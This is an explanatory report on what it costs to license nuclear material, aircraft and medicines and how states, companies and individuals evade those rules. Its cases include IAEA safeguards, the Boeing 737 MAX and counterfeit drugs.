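The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $971.5 million, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It must recover $818.8 million of that, or 84%, from applicants and licence holders. About $631 million comes from annual fees and $188 million from charges for particular services, such as reviewing an application.

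The commission charges $337 per hour of staff time for most services. Applicants for advanced reactors pay $154, because Congress decided that they should not cover the agency's overheads. The full rate rose from $318 in 2025 even though the commission cut its staff budget. Many employees had resigned, so the cost of offices, computers and management was spread over fewer working hours.

Annual fees vary with the work each type of licence creates for the regulator. Each of the country's 95 operating reactors pays $5.55 million. A plant that makes fuel from highly enriched uranium pays $5.83 million, about three times as much as one that uses low-enriched uranium. A typical medical licence holder pays $23,300.

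The commission budgets $682.4 million for its work on power reactors, or $7.2 million per operating reactor. The per-reactor figure overstates the cost of supervising an existing reactor, because the total includes reviews of new ones. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even $7.2 million comes to less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Most of the money goes to preventing accidents, and a small part to keeping material out of the wrong hands.

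### The bill for one reactor design

Applicants spend far more on preparing their evidence than on fees. NuScale Power, an American company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor. It said the application cost more than $500 million and took over two million hours of work. The commission's staff finished their technical review in 2020, and the certification took effect in 2023.

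If the commission's staff spent 200,000 hours on such a review, the charge at today's full hourly rate would be $67 million, about 13% of the $500 million NuScale spent. But NuScale would have needed some of the same engineering even without a regulator, so not all of its spending was a compliance cost.

Approval did not guarantee sales. NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, cancelled its project in 2023 after the expected price of the power rose. The company had meanwhile redesigned the reactor to produce more power, which required a new review that ended in 2025.

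The government has since tried to make reviews cheaper. An executive order of May 2025 required the commission to set deadlines for its decisions and cap its fees, and the 2026 fee rule introduces the caps. Taxpayers will have to cover any cost above the cap unless the commission does less checking.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A state first declares its nuclear facilities, their designs and the material in each. The operator weighs and samples the material and records everything that enters or leaves, and the state sends those records to the IAEA. At regular intervals the operator also takes a full inventory. Inspectors then compare the books with the reports, count containers and take their own measurements of a sample. They calculate:

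material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If the inventory finds 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That would be unremarkable if the measurements were accurate to within 5 kg, but alarming if they were accurate to within 0.5 kg.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows inspectors that someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recommends the same standard for controls on AI chips. If the seals are intact and the cameras have recorded nothing suspicious, inspectors can rely on earlier measurements instead of repeating them all. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000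 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

The agency bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the definition allows for losses during processing. A bomb can be made with less, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

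The faster a state could turn the material into bomb parts, the more often inspectors need to check it. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the agency assumes that the state has already built the secret workshops it would need and tested the rest of the weapon. The agency may inspect less often if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
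|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Up to a year | 1 year |

The method works best at power stations, where the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is weakest at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. A large reprocessing plant might extract 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

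In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its pilot reprocessing plant in Tokai could not account for 206 kg of the roughly 6,900 kg of plutonium it had handled over 25 years. Further study attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste and errors in earlier estimates, leaving 59 kg unaccounted for. Nobody has shown that any was stolen, but accounting alone could not have ruled out theft. Inspectors at reprocessing plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and a nearly constant presence.

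### The cost of safeguards

In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the European Union warned that members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of their regular contributions for 2025. That implies a regular budget of a little under €400 million. Safeguards usually take about two-fifths of it, so they cost roughly €150 million a year, not counting voluntary contributions.

In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, the agency's head of safeguards told Nuclear Engineering International. Combining these figures from neighbouring years gives approximate unit costs:

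| Measure | Number a year | Approximate cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,300 | €115,000 |
| Verification activities | 3,000 | €50,000 |
| Days in the field | 14,000 | €11,000 |

The average facility receives about 11 inspector-days a year, but the number varies widely because some locations hold very little material. The cost per visit is about a third of what the chemical weapons inspectorate spends per industry inspection, although the two budgets cover different work.

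The safeguards budget may not stay this low. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, on the draft budget for 2027, the European Union expected safeguards to need more money because the amount of material and the number of facilities keep growing. As with biological weapons, the budget excludes what governments spend on intelligence. It also excludes sanctions and military action against suspected weapons programmes.

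### Secret sites and missing material

Most of the known cases of evasion involve secret sites rather than diversion from declared ones.

| State | What it concealed | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, until 1991 | Uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| North Korea, until 1992 | Plutonium it had separated before inspections began | IAEA analysis of samples |
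| Libya, until 2003 | A centrifuge programme bought from the Khan network | Intelligence and a seized shipment |
| Syria, until 2007 | A reactor | Intelligence, before Israel bombed it |
| Iran, from the 1980s | Enrichment work, and material at several other sites | Exiles, intelligence and IAEA samples |

IAEA inspections failed seriously in Iraq. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. They had no practical way to inspect other buildings there, where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to divert the inspected fuel to make a single bomb, but the war stopped the work before it was finished.

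In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear work, including the manufacture of some equipment, and allow inspectors into more places at short notice. By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states. It is voluntary, so a state that wants to hide something can decline it.

Inspectors caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium at a declared site. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but in 2002 it expelled the inspectors and then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been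 under seal. It tested a bomb in 2006. The accounting had worked, but other states could not or would not force North Korea to comply.

In an earlier case of diversion, India used a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. But India had not joined the treaty, and inspectors did not cover the reactor. No state is publicly known to have secretly removed a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility while inspectors were continuously tracking it. Such a diversion might have gone unnoticed, particularly at a large reprocessing plant, but the states that built weapons programmes evidently preferred secret sites.

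The Khan network shows why controlling the material is not enough. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's weapons programme. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They used workshops and trading companies in countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where export controls were weak or officials did not recognise the parts.

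American and British intelligence agencies had been watching Khan's network, and in October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya abandoned its programme two months later. In 2004 the Security Council required every state to control exports of such equipment. Khan confessed on television that year, received a pardon and spent five years under house arrest.

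### Iran

Iran has used both declared and undeclared sites. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2009 Western governments revealed a second plant, under a mountain at Fordow. Iran then operated both under inspection. The IAEA also concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three other locations, and it could not tell whether the material was still outside safeguards. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

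By mid-June 2025, Iran had openly accumulated far more enriched uranium than it needed for power. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified nearly all of it. Safeguards allowed other governments to see how close Iran was getting to a weapon but could not stop it.

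Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the inspectors left. Iran later agreed to procedures for their return, then cancelled the agreement in November. The two countries attacked again in February 2026. Between then and June, inspectors visited only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the power station at Bushehr. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and by the end of July 2025 it had already told Iran that a check was overdue (IAEA, 2026).

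An interim peace accord in June 2026 raised hopes that inspections in Iran would resume. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the accord required inspections, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said none were planned. Inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). They were still waiting in November, and Bushehr was the only site they had visited in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

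Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 bombing began, and inspectors have never seen it. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran may have moved its uranium there, left it buried in damaged tunnels or taken it elsewhere. No one can tell from outside whether Iran has diverted it.

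Such plants are harder to track when a state gives late notice of them. The agency's current rule requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The original rule allowed the state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the current rule in 2021. It is the only state with both significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule.

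More undeclared material may exist elsewhere. In August 2026, nearly 19 years after the bombing of the reactor, Syria's transitional government reported finding nuclear material, according to Vindobona's *IAEA Expresses Concern* (2026).

### Smuggling and undercover tests

Thieves and smugglers have obtained much less than states have. From 1993 through 2024, governments reported nearly 4,400 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database, about 350 of which were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. Most of the rest involved lost, stolen or wrongly discarded material, such as a radioactive source in scrap metal. Reporting is voluntary, so the database does not cover every incident.

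Only a few cases have involved material suitable for a bomb. One of the largest was in Prague in 1994, when police seized 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of a significant quantity. Several seizures in that period involved material from the former Soviet Union, where security and record-keeping had deteriorated. A plant without accurate records of its uranium may not notice a theft until police find the material.

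Licensing is weaker for the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. These cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but someone could use ordinary explosives to spread their radioactive material in a "dirty bomb". Regulators rank the sources from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has tested American controls on them three times.

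In 2007 undercover investigators obtained a licence from the commission for a company that did not exist, and could have bought a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. They withdrew another application after state officials planned to visit the company's office first, according to the GAO. The commission suspended its licensing programme and then introduced stricter checks on new applicants. In the next test, which the GAO reported in 2016, officials stopped two of three attempts. In the third, investigators obtained a licence and sellers agreed to supply a category 2 quantity.

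GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the most recent test, in which investigators used forged licences to buy category 3 quantities from two American vendors, then returned the material unopened. A third order failed because the licence was identified as a fake, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three tests with a handful of attempts each cannot give a reliable failure rate, but they show that the same weakness lasted for years.

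GAO recommended that vendors confirm category 3 licences with the regulator and that licences become harder to forge. The commission agreed with the first recommendation, but its members could not decide on the rule in March 2024 and had taken no further action by March 2026. The commission expects to finish work on security features for licences in early 2027. The delay is hard to justify, because GAO estimates that a dirty bomb containing a category 3 quantity of radioactive material could cause billions of dollars in damage, and checking licences with the regulator would cost very little by comparison.

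### Why uranium and plutonium can be controlled

Nuclear licensing depends heavily on the physics of the material. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235 and cannot be used directly in a bomb. A state must first enrich it, or irradiate it in a reactor and extract the plutonium. Both routes need specialised plants and equipment that few companies make, so governments can control who gets the equipment. Most lawful users don't need weapons-grade material, so regulators can restrict it without shutting down the nuclear industry.

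Uranium and plutonium are also countable. Nobody can copy a kilogram of uranium, and a stolen kilogram leaves a gap in someone's inventory. Instruments can measure how enriched a sample is, which helps inspectors distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. Processing leaves microscopic particles that are hard to remove completely, so an inspector who wipes a cloth across a wall can find evidence of work done years earlier.

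These advantages have limits. The 25 kg of uranium-235 in a significant quantity would form a metal ball about the size of a grapefruit, and highly enriched uranium gives off so little radiation that shielding can hide it from border detectors. Centrifuge plants are much smaller and use far less electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1940s and 1950s, so satellites may miss them. Inventories also can't track the spread of knowledge about how to build centrifuges.

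## What does it cost to license aircraft and medicines, and who evades the rules?

The United States spends about $1.8 billion a year to license and supervise civil aviation and about $2.5 billion a year to do the same for medicines. Almost nobody builds or flies airliners in secret. The most costly recent failure, the Boeing 737 MAX, involved a licensed company that misled its regulator. Unlicensed sellers are a much bigger problem in medicines than in aviation, because medicines are small, valuable and easy to imitate. Some licensed drug factories also cheat, and the regulator inspects foreign factories less thoroughly.

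### Certificates for designs, factories, aircraft and airlines

In 1958, Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. An airliner needs several FAA approvals before it can carry passengers. A type certificate approves the design of the aircraft and its parts, and a production certificate allows the company to build copies, as Mark and Scher explain. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The airline needs an operator certificate for its crews, maintenance and procedures, and its pilots and mechanics hold their own licences.

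The FAA's safety office has $1.80 billion and the equivalent of 7,482 full-time staff for fiscal year 2026, according to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. The agency has asked for $1.84 billion and 7,605 staff for 2027. This is about 8% of the FAA's total budget, most of which pays for air traffic control and airports. The office oversees 308,793 aircraft, 7,066 air operators and 1,312 approved manufacturers, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. Its 2026 budget averages about $5,800 per aircraft, although a large airliner takes far more of its time than a private two-seater.

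The companies and people the FAA licenses pay very little of this directly. Fees for certification work and for the aircraft and drone registries should bring in about $14.5 million in 2026, less than 1% of what the safety office costs. Passengers pay instead, through a trust fund financed mainly by taxes on air tickets, cargo and fuel, which would supply 96% of the FAA's operating budget under the 2027 request.

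Manufacturers spend far more on certification than the FAA does, but they rarely publish the cost separately from the rest of development. By industry rules of thumb, certification costs about $1 million for a very simple aeroplane, $25 million for a larger private aircraft and hundreds of millions for an airliner. The FAA's share is easier to estimate. Its staff spent about 110,000 hours on the 737 MAX over five years. At the safety office's present cost of roughly $120 per staff hour, that would be $13 million, compared with the billions Boeing spent developing the aircraft.

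Delay can cost more than the tests themselves. In October 2025 Boeing recorded a $4.9 billion loss on its 777X, mainly because certification was taking longer than planned. Engineering problems had also held up the aircraft, so not all of the loss is a cost of regulation.

### Manufacturers' staff as inspectors

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every drawing and test itself, so it delegates much of the work to 8,452 "designees". These are private individuals, including doctors who examine pilots, who may approve certain things on its behalf. The FAA has also authorised 72 organisations, including Boeing, to run units of employees who act for the agency. A Boeing engineer in such a unit might check that a colleague's design for a wing part meets the FAA's standard, and then sign the approval.

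Delegation saves the government a lot of money. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. Congress gave the safety office about $1.34 billion that year, so its budget would have more than doubled. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than an outsider could.

The weakness is that the person checking the work depends on the company for salary and promotion. At the time of the MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that a House of Representatives committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

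### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

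Boeing wanted to let airlines move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the system to low speeds and gave it much more power over the aircraft's tail. According to the Department of Justice, two Boeing technical pilots concealed the change from the FAA group that decided what pilots must learn. The group therefore left MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals did not mention it.

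Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

Some FAA engineers and test pilots knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, which could have led the agency to ask more questions, but the staff responsible for training didn't know about the change. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated almost nine in ten of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently.

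A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software because it assumed that a warning to pilots would reduce the risk enough. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing another 157 people.

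### The cost of the grounding and the reforms

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Compensation to airlines, disrupted production and other direct costs came to about $20 billion for Boeing, enough to fund the FAA's safety office at its present level for 11 years. The FAA's checks therefore cost little compared with an error they miss. A bigger regulator would not necessarily have prevented the crashes, though, because the people who most needed the information did not have it.

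The criminal case had less effect than the grounding. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of that was compensation to airlines, and the criminal fine was only $244 million. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but then settled again, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee to stand trial.

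A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and forbids them to interfere with staff who act for the FAA. It also requires the FAA to approve new appointees to that role. Changing daily practice has taken much longer. According to the FAA workforce plan, the agency did not publish a revised order on overseeing these staff until fiscal year 2025. Its safety budget has grown by about a third since 2019, only slightly more than consumer prices.

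In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The failure was in production rather than design, and it came after five years of intense attention to Boeing. At the end of fiscal year 2025 the FAA had only 57 front-line inspectors for the manufacture of large transport aircraft, and it expects to have 53 a year later. Across all fields, it hired 338 safety inspectors that year and lost 424. The 2027 budget request would add 45 posts for overseeing manufacturers and operators, for $5.3 million. *FAA Seeks Slight Funding Boost For Modernization And Safety* (Broderick) reports that the new posts would strengthen surveillance at Boeing and other manufacturers.

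The FAA found an effective penalty short of closing the factory. After the panel blew out, it limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and it did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. It had also taken back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that power in September 2025. That month it proposed fines of only $3.1 million for the panel and other violations. The production limit mattered much more to Boeing, because airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery.

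### Forged parts and unlicensed flights

Most evasion of aviation rules is smaller and involves peripheral companies. AOG Technics, a small British company, sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged paperwork between 2019 and 2023. Mechanics at the Portuguese airline TAP noticed that a part described as new looked worn and asked the engine's manufacturer, which confirmed that the certificate was false. Airlines then had to search their fleets and ground some aircraft. AOG's director pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025.

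Some pilots also sell flights without a commercial licence. The footballer Emiliano Sala died in 2019 when the private aircraft carrying him crashed into the English Channel. Its pilot was not qualified to carry paying passengers, and a British court jailed the man who had arranged the flight for 18 months. A small aircraft on an unlicensed charter looks the same as one on a lawful private trip, so inspectors usually need a tip or a payment record to detect the offence.

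### Drones are harder to license

The FAA has much less control over small drones. Anyone who flies one for work must pass a test and register it. Hobbyists must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more. Registration costs $5 and lasts three years. The FAA expects to collect $1.7 million from these fees in 2026, or about 340,000 registrations. That suggests roughly a million registrations are valid at any time. Nobody knows how many owners fail to register, because American shops do not have to report their sales.

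The FAA also oversees 492,313 certified drone pilots, about a third of all its active pilots. Between October 2022 and June 2024, it proposed fines totaling $341,413 for only 27 drone operators, while receiving more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. Some of those sightings were probably birds or other aircraft, but the FAA was almost certainly missing most offenders.

Police may be unable to identify a drone's operator even after a serious incident. In December 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police spent around £790,000 on the investigation without identifying a culprit, and wrongly arrested a couple who later received £200,000 in compensation. They could not prove how many drones there had been, and they lacked the registration number, maintenance records and wreck that investigators of an airliner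 accident start with.

Since March 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule that most drones must broadcast their identity and position. This helps police trace a careless owner, but a determined offender can switch the signal off or build a drone without it. In 2025 the FAA also proposed replacing most individual waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight with standard requirements, so it would no longer have to examine each operation separately. This seems a sensible use of inspectors' time for large numbers of similar, low-risk flights, but it would not solve the problem of unregistered drones.

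### How a medicine gets its licence

In the United States, a company must test a new drug in the laboratory and in animals before it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin human trials. The trials may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but an ethics board must also approve each study. Early trials look mainly at safety and dose, and later ones test whether the drug works in larger groups of patients.

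The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. FDA reviewers examine the full trial data and often reanalyse them, while inspectors may visit trial sites and the factory. Citeline, a pharmaceutical news and data company, reported a median review time of 11.8 months for novel drugs at the FDA's drugs centre. Approval covers specific uses and a specific manufacturing process, so the company needs further permission for major changes.

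Monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale, because trials with a few thousand patients can miss rare or slow harms. Companies must forward reports of side effects to the FDA, which can require new studies or warnings, or withdraw approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tens of millions of people had already taken it, and Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

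### Drug companies pay for reviews, taxpayers for inspections

The FDA's human drugs programme has $2.50 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Companies' fees provide $1.81 billion of it, or 73%, up from 65% in 2021. A company now pays $4.6 million to apply to sell a new drug if the application includes clinical data, and $416,857 a year for each approved product in the programme. Makers of generic drugs (copies of medicines whose patents have expired) pay $375,684 per application, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

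Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when companies were complaining that reviews could take more than two years. It must renew the law every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fees pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepts target dates for its decisions. Critics worry that this arrangement makes the agency too eager to please the companies that fund it. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis, and the corrected results showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

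The fees also affect which work the agency can afford. The *Food and Drug Administration Operating Plan for FY 2026* divides the drugs programme mainly between the agency's headquarters centre, which reviews applications, and its field staff, who do inspections.

| | Drugs centre | Field work |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $2,231 million | $235 million |
| Staff | 5,813 | 1,063 |
| Share paid by taxes | 22% | 68% |

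Less than a tenth of the money goes to field work, which receives only $9.3 million of the programme's $1.13 billion in prescription-drug fees. Companies have more reason to pay for faster decisions on their products than for inspectors who might shut a factory. When Congress limits taxpayer funding, inspection is therefore at much greater risk than review.

### How much of a drug's cost comes from regulation?

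Estimates of what it costs to develop a drug differ by billions of dollars, partly because they count different things. Direct cost is what a company spends on a successful drug. Most estimates add spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

| Drugs studied | Direct cost | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Data from 2000–2018, mean | $173 million | $879 million |
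| 38 drugs approved in 2019, median | $150 million | $708 million |
| The same 38 drugs, mean | $369 million | $1.31 billion |
| Estimate published in 2014, mean | $340 million | $2.56 billion |

The first row comes from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, and the next two from *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. The mean for the 38 drugs is nearly twice the median because a few were extremely expensive. The last estimate, quoted in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, is by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues. They used confidential data from drug companies, so their estimate is harder for outsiders to check than the newer figures. A drug usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval.

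The application fee is less than 3% of even the lowest mean direct cost. Waiting for a decision can cost more than the fee. If a company has invested $500 million in a drug and needs a 10% annual return, a year's review costs it $50 million, about 11 times the fee.

Trials are the largest expense, but not all of them are a cost of regulation, because a company would need some evidence anyway to persuade doctors and insurers and to protect itself against lawsuits. Avik Roy of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, put most of the blame on the FDA's requirements for large final-stage trials. He said the cost per drug, adjusted for inflation, had risen from $100 million in 1975 to $1.3 billion in 2005, according to RAPS's *Report Phase III clinical trials behind increase*. But regulation alone cannot explain the increase. The law already required proof of effectiveness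 in 1975, and more of the later drugs treated chronic illnesses, which need longer trials.

Dietary supplements give some idea of what drug companies would do if they did not have to prove that their products work. American law does not require this proof from supplement sellers, and few of them pay for large trials. Drug companies would probably also cut much of their spending on final-stage trials if the law allowed it, and society would lose the information those trials provide. Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and without the rule companies could sell many of the others. Part of the apparent compliance cost is therefore the cost of discovering that a drug does not work.

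The FDA's 2027 budget proposes a faster route into first human trials, partly because companies have been moving early studies abroad, according to BioSpace's *FDA's 2027 budget proposes permanent rare disease vouchers, easier entry to clinic*. This could save time without weakening the evidence needed for approval, provided the animal and laboratory data are good enough to protect volunteers.

### How many medicines are fake or faulty?

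The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2017 that 10.5% of medicines in low- and middle-income countries were substandard or falsified. Substandard medicines come from authorised makers but fail quality tests, while falsified ones carry deliberately false claims about their identity, contents or source. The estimate is the share that failed among 48,218 samples from 88 countries, pooled from 100 studies published between 2007 and 2016. The WHO also estimated that spending on these medicines was about $30 billion a year.

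The 10.5% estimate is less precise than it looks. Many researchers collected samples wherever they could or where they expected to find bad medicines. Malaria drugs and antibiotics made up most of the samples, and laboratories used different tests. A later review by Sachiko Ozawa and colleagues (2018) reached a similar figure, 13.6%, but relied largely on the same kind of evidence.

The pooled figure is also not a rate of evasion, because it doesn't separate deliberate failures from others, such as a tablet that lost its strength in a hot warehouse even though everyone obeyed the law. It does show that an official licence is weak protection where regulators have few laboratories and inspectors. Models commissioned by the WHO suggest that bad antibiotics might cause between 72,000 and 169,000 child deaths from pneumonia a year, though these estimates also depend on assumptions about how often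 a child receives a second, effective treatment.

Online pharmacies bring unlicensed medicines into richer countries. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, whose members license American pharmacies, has reviewed thousands of websites that sell prescription drugs and found that about 95% break the law or the association's safety standards. That figure measures sites rather than sales, and illegal sellers open many sites because they expect to lose some. Between December 2024 and May 2025, police in 90 countries, coordinated by Interpol, shut about 13,000 websites, social media pages and other online channels and seized 50 million doses of illicit medicines. A seller abroad can replace a closed site within days, so such operations are unlikely to reduce sales for long.

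### Factories the inspectors rarely see

Many American medicines, or their ingredients, come from factories in India and China. The FDA can inspect a foreign plant and block its products at the border, but it has usually announced foreign visits weeks in advance, while American plants normally get no warning. A manager with a month's notice can clean equipment and remove incriminating papers. The FDA has set aside $10 million this year to pilot unannounced foreign inspections. Foreign factories that make finished generic drugs pay an annual fee of $245,033, which is $15,000 more than American ones pay but still small for a plant that may supply millions of patients.

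Inspections almost stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and recovered slowly. The Government Accountability Office found that the FDA carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019. The Associated Press calculated in 2024 that the agency had not visited about 2,000 registered factories, 42% of the total, in at least five years.

In early 2023 contaminated eye drops from a factory in Chennai, India, infected 81 Americans. Four died and 14 lost vision. The FDA first inspected the factory only after doctors and public health officials had traced the infections. Countries with smaller regulators are more exposed. About 70 children died in The Gambia in 2022 after taking Indian cough syrups contaminated with industrial chemicals. There too, officials found the problem after doctors noticed an unusual cluster of deaths.

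Employees can expose fraud that inspectors miss. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy, discovered that the company had invented test data for many of its generic drugs, and contacted the FDA in 2005. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and paid $500 million, of which Thakur received about $49 million. The reward was large enough to justify a serious personal risk, but American patients kept taking some of the company's drugs during the eight years before the plea.

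### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Pharmacies may make, or "compound", a medicine for a patient who cannot use the standard product, for example because of an allergy. The FDA does not review compounded drugs before sale. In 2012, contaminated injections from a Massachusetts compounder killed more than 60 people. Congress then created a category of larger compounders that register with the FDA and accept its inspections. In 2026 their fees will pay for only four staff in the FDA's drugs programme, although the agency also uses tax money to oversee them.

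Compounders may also copy an approved drug while it is in short supply. In 2022 the FDA declared shortages of semaglutide (Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound). Online clinics began selling compounded versions, often for $200 to $300 a month, when Wegovy's list price was $1,349. This was largely lawful for a time, and it gave many people a treatment they could not otherwise get.

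The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in October 2024, reconsidered after compounders sued, and confirmed its decision that December. It declared the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025 and told compounders to stop making copies by late May at the latest. Judges refused to block either decision. Compounders argued that patients still could not find or afford the branded drugs. The manufacturers replied that a shortage exception should not become a permanent way to avoid approval and patents.

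Many sellers carried on by changing the dose or adding a vitamin and calling the product personalised. The law allows a pharmacy to change a drug when a prescriber decides the difference matters for a particular patient. To tell a real medical need from a pretext, an inspector would have to examine individual prescriptions, and one company might have thousands. By July 2025 the FDA had received 605 reports of adverse events with compounded semaglutide and 545 with compounded tirzepatide. Most state-licensed pharmacies do not have to report adverse events, so the true number could be much higher. The reports do not prove that the product caused the harm.

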